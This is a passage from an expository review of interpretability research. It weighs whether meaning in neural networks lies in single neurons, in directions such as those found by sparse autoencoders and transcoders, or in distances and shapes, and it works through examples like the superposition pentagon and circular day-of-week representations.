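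Ye and colleagues also tested a network with random, untrained weights, which scored 0.798. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on training, and the similarity between neurons and sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence than it seems. The same problem affects a test of redundancy, which checks whether a simple concept such as "words starting with S" is split among several features. Neurons had a nearly perfect score of 0.000, compared with 0.087 for sparse autoencoders, but the untrained network scored 0.007.

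### Many learned features turn out to be neurons

The strongest recent evidence that single neurons are readable comes from transcoders, which researchers built to avoid entangled neurons. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using only a few items at a time from a long learned list. Each item, called a transcoder feature, has an input direction that determines when it activates and an output direction that it adds to the result.

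In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of these features reproduce neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such a match is very unlikely by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, where each direction has 2,560 numbers, a random direction would typically have a similarity below 0.1 with even the closest neuron.

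Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Two-thirds of the way through each model, neuron features produced between 38% and 83% of all feature activations, and more than half in all but three transcoders. They made up a much smaller share of the features. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they were 8.9% of the features but produced 63.8% of the activations. This explains how Ye and colleagues could find that most transcoder features had no close counterpart in the original layer, even though the minority that do have one activate far more often.

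They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. If a feature belongs to the original network, it should appear in both transcoders. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Items in the transcoder's list | Items that recur in the second run | Recurring items that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | All other items that recur |
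|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred in transcoder feature lists of every size, while most other features did not. Lengthening the list from 256,000 to a million features added only 1,600 recurring ones. But in the longest list, slightly more than half of the recurring features were not neuron features, so neurons do not account for all of a transcoder's stable features.

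Another test measured how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The whole transcoder's responses had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's. The neuron features alone did equally well, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

The neuron share depends on how researchers train the transcoder, including where its items start. In the transcoders from the seed comparison, neuron features produced only 13% to 25% of activations, far less than in the public transcoder for the same model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the items at the neurons' input directions, 92% ended training close to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Some items barely move during training, so they may end near a neuron because they started there.

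### Readable at the peak, mixed lower down

A neuron feature in the transcoder usually activates on only about a third of the inputs that activate its neuron, and these tend to be the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether neurons are easier to interpret from their strongest activations. They used an automated test of how well a judge can tell apart the examples that activate different neurons or features. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range of activations. The neurons' weaker activations fell into several coherent but largely unrelated groups.

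Distances include differences on weakly active neurons, so knowing what each neuron's peak activations mean is enough to explain a distance only if strong activations account for most of it.

Depth in the network also matters. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were almost absent from the early layers but produced more than half of activations from about the middle onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more entangled, which would make a transcoder less likely to copy them.

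Neurons also miss very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each of 1,500 bigrams (pairs of consecutive words or word fragments). The example that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right bigram in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Yet the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 at separating text with the bigram from text without it. A neuron can score almost perfectly on such a test while responding most strongly to something else, which is another reason for caution about the probing scores that Ye and colleagues report.

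Newer designs may narrow this gap. Gemma 4 26B divides its feed-forward layers into many small groups of neurons and uses only a few groups at a time. Its neurons passed the bigram check in 20.1% of cases, perhaps because it has many more of them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe a case in which a mixture of neurons is clearer than any one of them. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three entangled neurons in one layer and has no neuron dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons isolate the colour. They acknowledge that they ran no systematic human evaluation, so their comparisons of readability rest on automated scores.

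### Apparent entanglement may hide one pattern

Some neurons may look entangled only because people have not noticed what the examples that activate them share. According to Shilov and colleagues, Nick Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) that much apparent entanglement arises when a network generalises repeatedly across related patterns. Cammarata worked on OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain every neuron in GPT-2.

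A neuron that seems to mix unrelated topics may have a single function. Shilov and colleagues describe work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that a set of 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B carries out addition in base ten. The model uses them for ordinary sums and also for questions about months, weekdays and hours. An annotator who saw "7 + 5" next to a question about the month after next might call such a neuron entangled without realizing that both require addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features in public transcoders that match these neurons, and removing their contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

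The proposal is hard to assess from examples alone, because a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things. In a fair test, the observer would name the shared pattern and then use it to predict how the neuron responds to subjects on which nobody has tested it. Someone who thinks a neuron performs addition could predict its activation on questions about musical intervals or floors of a building. If no such prediction works for the neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boar, the simpler conclusion is that it responds to two unrelated things.

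### Counting readable neurons

Researchers could measure how common readable neurons are by drawing neurons at random from every layer of several networks. One group of people would write a description of each neuron after studying examples from several collections that cover all levels of activation. A second group would then predict the neuron's response to new inputs from the description alone. The new inputs should include near misses, such as text about the year 2001 for a neuron that supposedly responds to the year 2000. The same people should also judge random directions and neurons from untrained networks, without knowing which is which. A sample of 400 neurons per network would estimate each network's share of readable neurons to within about five percentage points.

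The researchers would have to decide in advance how to count a neuron whose strong activations share a clear theme but whose weak ones do not. They would also have to decide whether to count every neuron equally or give more weight to those that activate often. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the same neuron features made up about a tenth of the list but nearly two-thirds of the activations, so the choice of weighting for neurons could decide whether the answer is "few" or "most".

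## The case that meaning lies in directions that cross neurons

Many interpretability researchers think that networks usually represent features with mixtures of neurons, like the one that isolates "red" in Gemma 3 4B. In their view, each feature has its own direction, and a neuron looks entangled because it contributes to many directions at once.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea grew out of work on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one fixed direction led from male words to female ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that neural networks work this way in general. They suggested that an activation vector is a sum of features that people can understand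 one at a time, each with its own direction:

z ≈ x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly the input shows that feature. Only the way features are stored is linear, and a network may need many nonlinear layers to detect a dog in a picture. But once it has stored "dog" along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can recover it with a single weighted sum, which is why Elhage and colleagues expect networks to use this format.

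In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the term up to 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. Researchers use the term for different claims. The strong version holds that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version that they represent some of them that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows for features that aren't represented as directions.

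A causal version, from Park and colleagues, starts with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It requires that the differences between the words in each pair share a subspace, that a weighted sum can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues found such directions for gender, translation and country–capital pairs in the language model Llama 2 7B, but not for part–whole relations. Their theory covers only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem.

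They propose a version that an experiment can refute. It names one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs, and holds if some weights v and constant b keep the average error small:

average of error(v · z(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where y(x) is the true value of the feature and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. A separate claim, which needs a separate test, is that the network uses the direction to produce its output.

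Whether researchers find a direction for a feature can depend on how they define the feature. Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Weighted sums of its activations identified black and white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. How often two things appear together in the training data also matters. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in text, but not between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often.

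The weak version is enough to contradict the sceptic's claim that directions are no more readable than neurons. Explaining distances takes much more than the weak version, because a distance depends on every difference between two activation vectors, including any that no readable direction captures.

### Storing more features than neurons

A layer of 384 neurons has room for only 384 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could store more features than that, so they built networks small enough to draw. They generated inputs as lists of features. Each feature was absent with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compressed this list x into a shorter list z and then tried to rebuild it:

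z = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀz + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the score of z along every feature's direction, which we can call the feature's readout. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and a z of two numbers, what the network stored depended on how sparse the features were. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

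Two terms in the error explain this. For a network without the step that replaces negative totals with zero, the error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖fᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (fⱼ · fᵢ)²

The term on the left shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The term on the right, called interference, grows when directions are not at right angles. In a network like this, storing an extra feature always increases the right term by at least as much as it reduces the left one. Replacing negative totals with zero can reduce the harm from interference. If only one feature is present, negative interference does no harm, and a negative constant b can cancel small positive interference.

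Most of the remaining damage occurs when several features are present at once, which happens less often when features are sparser. With five features, two or more are present in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but in only 8% at 90%.

### The pentagon

The five directions, numbered in order around the pentagon, are 72 degrees apart and each have a length of 1. The readout of one feature when another is present is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. The table shows the readouts before and after the network adds a constant of −0.31 and replaces negative totals with zero.

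| Features present | Readouts of features 1 to 5 | After the constant and the zero step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature cleanly when it appears alone. The reading is 0.69 instead of 1, but for a feature at full strength the network can correct this by making all the directions about 20% longer and adjusting the constant to match. It also recovers two neighbouring features when they appear together. But features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, nearly cancel, so each reads only 0.19 and the network loses both. It also wrongly detects feature 2, because f₁ + f₃ is the same vector as 0.62 × f₂, and no later layer could tell the two cases apart.

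Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear" how far these results generalise to real networks. The pentagon shows that superposition can happen and can make features unrecoverable, but not how often either occurs in a language model.

### What superposition does to distances

In the pentagon, two inputs with one feature each are 1.18 apart if their features are neighbours and 1.90 apart if they are not. Yet the five features are equally unrelated, because Elhage and colleagues generated each one independently. If each feature had its own neuron, every such pair of inputs would be 1.41 apart.

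Distances are even more misleading when an input combines features. An input with features 1 and 3 is 1.00 from an input with feature 1 alone, but only 0.38 from an input with feature 2 alone, so its nearest neighbour shares none of its features. These distances would mislead even a person who knew exactly what all five directions meant.

Larger layers reduce this problem. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large layer can store many features with little overlap. If the cosine similarity between any two directions stays between -0.1 and 0.1, the distances between single-feature inputs range only from 1.34 to 1.48. Small overlaps can still add up when an input has many features.

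Real features are not independent either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network like that of Elhage and colleagues to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. When the network had to compress this information into 200 numbers, the words' directions formed clusters, such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 numbers but returned when training also penalised large weights.

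The pentagon suggests why clustering helps. Feature 1 reads 0.69 by itself but 1 when its neighbour is also present. If two features often occur together, placing them close lets each strengthen the other's readout. For example, "December" can contribute to the readout of "Christmas". A short distance in such a network does mean something to people, but it may be that two things tend to appear together rather than that they are alike.

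### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Elhage and colleagues knew which features their networks had to store because they had generated the data. For a real network nobody has such a list, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this design:

c = max(0, Mz + b)

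ẑ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The encoder, on the top line, scores the activation vector z along each direction in a learned list, or dictionary, and sets negative scores to zero. The next line rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of those directions. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, and the researchers choose α to set the balance between them. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

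The penalty matters because a long list allows many ways to write the same vector. In the pentagon, an input with feature 2 alone is 1 × f₂, but it is also 1.62 × f₁ + 1.62 × f₃. Both sums rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the correct one because its weights total 1 rather than 3.24. When features 1 and 3 are really present, the penalty is lower for the wrong answer, because 0.62 × f₂ has a total weight of 0.62 and 1 × f₁ + 1 × f₃ has a total of 2. The method therefore depends on few features being present at once.

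In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a similar autoencoder to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. A single neuron in the model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained versions of the autoencoder on eight billion activation vectors that learned lists of 512 to 131,072 directions, and they studied one list of 4,096 in most detail.

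Researchers also tried to avoid entangled neurons by training networks without superposition, but the neurons were still entangled. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common patterns, each followed by a different word. If the neuron activates for only one pattern, the model must guess among three words the rest of the time, and its average prediction error is ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron activates for two patterns, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the entangled neuron even without superposition, so removing superposition does not guarantee readable neurons.

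### Are the learned directions easier to read?

Most of the human ratings come from older work on word vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that used the word intrusion task, in which people pick the word that does not belong in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". Faruqui and colleagues found in 2015 that people chose correctly 57% of the time for the original coordinates and 71% after the researchers rewrote the vectors as sparse sums. Agreement between raters rose from 70% to 77%. In an earlier study, Murphy and colleagues reported that accuracy rose from 46% to 92% with a related method.

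These experiments show that sparse sums can make a space easier for people to read, but they did not compare a sparse autoencoder with the neurons of a trained layer. Another weakness is that the task can have more than one right answer. In the list "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" for someone thinking of fruit and "orange" for someone thinking of operating systems.

For language models, most of the evidence comes from automated scoring. Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's explain-and-predict method to score directions in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The learned directions scored much higher than random directions and the layer's own axes. They also scored higher than directions found by the standard statistical methods of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis, which looks for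 directions whose scores are statistically independent. The comparison used 150 directions of each kind per layer.

The learned directions' advantage shrank in deeper layers. In layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the learned directions were barely better than the alternatives. The absolute scores were also modest. The first five directions on one list scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the direction that scored 0.55 was explained as words beginning with "w".

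The comparison also gives sparse autoencoders an advantage, because it uses the axes of the running list that all the layers share, and no elementwise step favours those axes. Cunningham and colleagues found these axes no more readable than random directions. They reported "mixed success" with feed-forward neurons. They found many directions that were more readable than the neurons, but many others never activated. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that feed-forward neurons and sparse autoencoders nearly tied.

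Newer automatic scores test explanations less strictly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes one in which the judge predicts only whether each new passage activates the direction, and the score is the share of correct predictions. A direction can score well even if its explanation does not predict how strongly the direction activates.

### Directions in image networks

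Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for readable directions in an early, 256-neuron layer of ResNet-50. They clustered the activation vectors by cosine similarity and used each cluster to define a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five top-activating images were, using a measure based on another image network.

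The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons and slightly higher than the directions from a sparse autoencoder. The neurons were not arbitrary axes, though. When Klindt and colleagues added pairs of neurons together, most of the sums were less readable than the better neuron of the pair. A sizable minority were more readable, and the least readable neurons gained the most.

The scores have a weakness, because a cluster contains inputs with similar activation vectors and so its top images will often look alike, just as the top sentences in BERT did. Klindt and colleagues partly addressed this with a harder test, in which a program had to choose which of two images activated a direction more strongly. They included images from the middle of the activation range, and the cluster directions still did better than the neurons. The gain was largest when the program compared colours and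 smaller when it compared object categories.

The team had human judgements only for neurons, so the program stood in for people. In early layers, its choices agreed moderately well with people's, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. Untrained networks also showed a gap between clusters and neurons, so training does not explain all of the clusters' advantage.

### What can be recovered in theory

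Even if networks store features along directions, it may be impossible to recover them all from the activations. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) addresses this problem by combining two areas of mathematics. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which a network trained to classify must represent the underlying features of its data as linear mixtures. Compressed sensing then gives conditions for recovering the features from these mixtures when few features are present at once.

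Their 2025 paper gives the second condition as a bound. If there are N possible features and at most K are present in any input, recovery is possible with high probability when the number of neurons M satisfies

M > C × K log(N / K)

for some constant C. With a million possible features and 100 present at once, K log(N / K) is about 920. Apart from the constant, a layer of roughly a thousand neurons could therefore hold a million recoverable features.

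The two bodies of mathematics do not yet form a single theory. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem about classifiers assumes as many neurons as features, whereas superposition is meant to explain networks with more features than neurons. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible solution. Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are already known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a sparse autoencoder's one-step encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery.

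The 2025 paper also directly tests, on a small scale, whether features add up. In an image network, adding the vector for a picture of an elephant to the vector for a picture of a pink ball gives roughly the vector for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically clear in the network's activations but absent in the pixels. However, simple addition cannot fully explain how networks represent pictures. If a network only added up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle with a red square would have the same vector as a red triangle with a blue square. The distance between the two pictures would then be zero, even though anyone could tell them apart.

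### A short list instead of every direction

Sceptics point out that people find themes in the top examples for any direction. Supporters of superposition can accept this, because they claim that only a limited list of directions has meaning.

A direction off the list would be hard to read. In the pentagon, for example, a direction halfway between features 1 and 2 gives each a score of 0.81, so it responds equally to two unrelated things. Its top examples would depend on which of the two is more common in the collection, much as the top examples for neuron 221 in BERT changed between collections. The low scores for random directions in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment also suggest that most directions have no stable meaning, although a few might lie close to a direction on the list.

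A good list would help to explain distances too. If Δᵢ is the difference between two inputs in the strength of feature i, then

‖z − z′‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ)

When the directions are at right angles, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, so a person could list the features that make two inputs far apart. When they are not, the sum also contains terms for the overlap between directions. For neighbouring features in the pentagon, the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 0.62 = 1.38. The 1s are real differences between the inputs, while the −0.62 comes only from storing five features in two dimensions. This breakdown is a substantial answer to the claim that distances must be meaningless because they are built from unreadable neurons.

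But a list can explain only the part of the activation vector that it reconstructs. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so the reconstructions had lost a good deal of information. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among.) If an outlier is far away because of something in the lost part, the list will not show why.

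### Lists that change as they grow

The most serious objection to dictionaries is that they depend on researchers' choices, especially how many directions to list. As the list grows, one direction may split into several narrower ones, and broader directions may disappear. Cunningham and colleagues found separate directions for apostrophes that usually come before "s", those in words like "don't", and those in words like "we'll", but not the general apostrophe direction a person might expect.

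The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network stores "apostrophe" and "negative verb" at right angles, and an input contains both at strength 1. Two separate directions need weights that total 2, while a single direction for the combination needs a weight of √2, or about 1.41. If the two features often occur together, training is likely to merge them into one item. A longer list has room for more such combinations, which take over inputs that a general apostrophe direction used to cover. The general direction may then respond to only some apostrophes, or drop off the list even though the network still uses it.

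Cunningham and colleagues also varied the sparsity penalty to look for a setting at which reconstruction suddenly improved, because that might have indicated the correct number of features. They found only a smooth trade-off, and took this as weak evidence that no single correct list of features exists. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder results also suggest this, since most of the items that were not copies of neurons changed from run to run.

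The usual reply to splitting is that people also describe things at several levels of detail. A botanist can call a plant an iris or a setosa, and neither description is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found that directions in long lists were about as readable as those in short lists, and that long lists reconstructed more of the activations. If the narrower directions lie close together, a researcher can group them to recover the broader one.

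This reply does not cover directions that are missing or that change between runs. Supporters can attribute these problems to the tool, since a one-step encoder cannot recover features optimally. Klindt and colleagues report that more powerful encoders recover more features and make them easier to interpret. There is also some evidence that the directions reflect more than the quirks of one autoencoder. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that different image networks usually matched each other better when compared by their sparse-autoencoder activations instead of their neurons. The networks also matched brain recordings better. Bricken and colleagues remained agnostic about whether networks are really made of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

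A direction can be meaningful to people even if no list of directions is uniquely correct, because people only need to be able to predict what it responds to. Explanations of distances are less secure because they depend on which list is used. Someone using a short list might attribute the distance between two sentences to one difference, "apostrophe", while someone using a longer list might attribute the same distance to two, "apostrophe in *don't*" and "apostrophe in *we'll*".

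## The case that meaning lies in distances and shapes

Turning a layer's axes leaves every Euclidean distance the same, as it did in the iris plot, so people can study the arrangement of points without readable neurons or a correct list of directions. On this view, a feature space is meaningful to people if inputs lie close together when people find them alike and far apart when people find them different.

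### Relations without resemblance

The idea comes from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the relations among mental representations should match the relations among the things they represent, even though a representation need not resemble the thing itself. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a square. Nothing in the mind has to have four equal sides to represent one, but people's representations of squares and rectangles should be more alike than their representations of squares and green flashes. Shepard and Chipman asked people to rank pairs of US states by how similar their shapes are, once from the names alone and once from outlines, and the two rankings largely agreed.

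Researchers now use the same method on networks and call it representational similarity analysis. They list the distances between all pairs of items in one space, do the same in another space, and check whether the two lists rank the pairs in the same order. Suppose one network places the square at a distance of 1 from the rectangle, the rectangle 5 from the flash and the square 6 from the flash. If another network has distances of 10, 20 and 21 for the same pairs, the order is the same and the rank correlation is 1. The method never compares a point in one space with a point in the other, so the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

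Cowley and colleagues used this method within one language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, to compare 18 expressions for forms of water, such as "icy water" and "snow", with temperatures in degrees. For each concept, they averaged the activations on text that expresses it and subtracted the average on text that does not. They then looked at changes, such as the change from icy to boiling water and the matching change from 1 °C to 100 °C. The pattern of similarities among the water changes had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the pattern among the temperature changes. When they shuffled the labels, the average was 0.31. (It is above zero because two changes that share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels.)

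Matching changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their top 20 sparse-autoencoder directions. Someone who read only the directions would have missed the connection. The match is partial, though, and depends on temperatures that Cowley and colleagues chose, such as 10 °C for fog.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the numbers 1 to 9. The researchers gave language models sentences that used numbers for counting, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another, yet the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks. After the researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's arrangement to fit another's,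 the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

The distances also resembled a known pattern in human behaviour. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and in the models the cosine similarity of two numbers fell as the gap between them grew. Hu and colleagues used similarity as a stand-in for reaction time and did not run their own tests on people.

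### Comparing distances with people's choices

The best-known direct comparison with people is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, which Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. They showed people a small patch of an image and two distorted copies, and asked which copy looked more like the original. They collected nearly half a million judgements, then checked whether the copy people chose was also closer to the original in the feature spaces of several image networks. Distances in these spaces matched people's choices more often than standard formulas that compare pixels or local patterns of brightness. This was true even of networks trained without human labels.

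A network could judge blur and noise well and still place a dog closer to a wheel than to a wolf. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested broader similarity using a large collection of odd-one-out choices. People had seen photographs of three objects and picked the one that did not belong. For a network, the odd one out is the object outside the most similar pair. If the similarities are 0.8 for dog and wolf, 0.3 for dog and wheel, and 0.2 for wolf and wheel, the odd one out is the wheel.

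Guessing matches the human answer a third of the time. People disagree with one another, so even an ideal predictor would match them only about two-thirds of the time. The networks scored between these two limits. Larger networks matched people no better than smaller ones, but the training data and training goal made a considerable difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues raised the agreement by learning a single linear transformation of the feature space from people's choices, and this also improved agreement with other sets of human judgements. The networks had therefore stored much of the information people use to judge similarity, but their original distances weighted it differently.

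Muttenthaler and colleagues went further in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They adjusted one network to match human choices, used it to label similarities in a much larger set of images, and trained other networks on those labels. The retrained networks matched human judgements more closely, on both fine distinctions and broad categories, and performed better on unfamiliar data. This is good evidence that distances can closely match human judgement, but researchers shouldn't assume they do in a network that hasn't been trained for it.

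### Distances between neurons

A distance can compare two neurons as well as two inputs. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, measured how similarly a layer responds to the images that most activate each neuron. For neuron i, they collect images that activate it strongly and average the activations of every neuron in the layer on those images. This gives a list, rᵢ. The distance between two neurons depends on the angle between their lists:

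d(i, j) = √[(1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2]

Suppose a layer has one neuron for huskies and another for malamutes, a similar breed. If husky images give average activations of (4, 3) and malamute images give (3, 4), the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the normalized distance is 0.14. If the second neuron instead responds to aircraft carriers, and husky and carrier images give averages of (4, 0) and (0, 4), the normalized distance is 0.71.

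Bykov and colleagues tested these distances on the output neurons of image classifiers, whose meanings are known because each neuron corresponds to one class. They compared the distances with three measures of how far apart the class names are in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and with one measure based on word vectors. Across eight networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.30 to 0.58. The average was 0.41 for a simpler distance that adds up the differences between two neurons' activations over all the images.

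These correlations are moderate, and none of the four measures records people's own ratings of similarity. WordNet also groups things by kind instead of appearance. In one network, the zebra neuron responded to lionfish images and the lionfish neuron to zebra images because both animals have stripes. Many people would see that as a similarity, but WordNet puts a mammal and a fish far apart.

Bykov and colleagues then looked for outlying neurons. In a controlled test, they trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and 10 handwritten digits, and gave five outlier detectors only the distances between the 210 output neurons. The detectors' average AUROC for picking out the digit neurons was 0.87 with the new distance and 0.80 with the simpler one. With the new distance, scores ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 depending on the detector.

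In a hidden layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, one of the most outlying neurons seemed to respond to Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for writing, but some of its photographs carry watermarks. The researchers added random Chinese characters to a set of images, and the neuron's activation separated the altered images from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94. They also found a neuron for Latin text in another network, DenseNet-121. That neuron still detected text after they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, though its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

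These neurons are a counterexample to the sceptic's claim that "outlier" has no human meaning in a network, because people can say what makes them odd. But distance only identified the neurons as unusual. The researchers still had to study images and run the watermark test to find out what they detect. Unusual neurons can also be harmless. In CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the most outlying neuron responded to white backgrounds, while other outliers seemed to respond to rare but ordinary things. And if many neurons in a layer had learned to detect watermarks, none of them would be outliers.

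### Days and months in circles

Some arrangements have a shape that people recognise. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse-autoencoder directions that had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In both models, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order.

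A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. On a circle with a radius of 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 along the direction that points to Monday, so telling the day after Monday from the day before requires the plane's other dimension. Engels and colleagues call a feature like this irreducible, which roughly means that no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

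They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. If so, people can interpret a shape that the network uses, even though no single axis of it has a complete meaning.

### Near and far along a curve

Points in order around a circle show that a network has stored a sequence, but not that the distances between them are proportional to anything. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a condition under which they would be. They suppose that the cosine similarity between the representations of two values, such as two dates, depends on how far apart the values are, and that it falls as the gap grows, at least while the gap is small. They prove that distances measured along the curve of points are then proportional to distances between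 the values. They assume nothing about cosine similarity between values that are far apart.

Dates that are further apart in the year can be more similar in a network's representation. Suppose a network represents the time of year as an angle t, which goes through 360 degrees in a year, and stores four numbers: cos t, sin t, cos 3t and sin 3t. The first two trace a circle. The other two go round three times as fast and bend the curve into extra dimensions. For two dates separated by an angle Δ, the cosine similarity is (cos Δ + cos 3Δ)/2, which is −0.25 for dates two months apart (60 degrees) and 0.25 for dates four months apart (120 degrees).

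| Months apart | Similarity on a plain circle | Similarity on the bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

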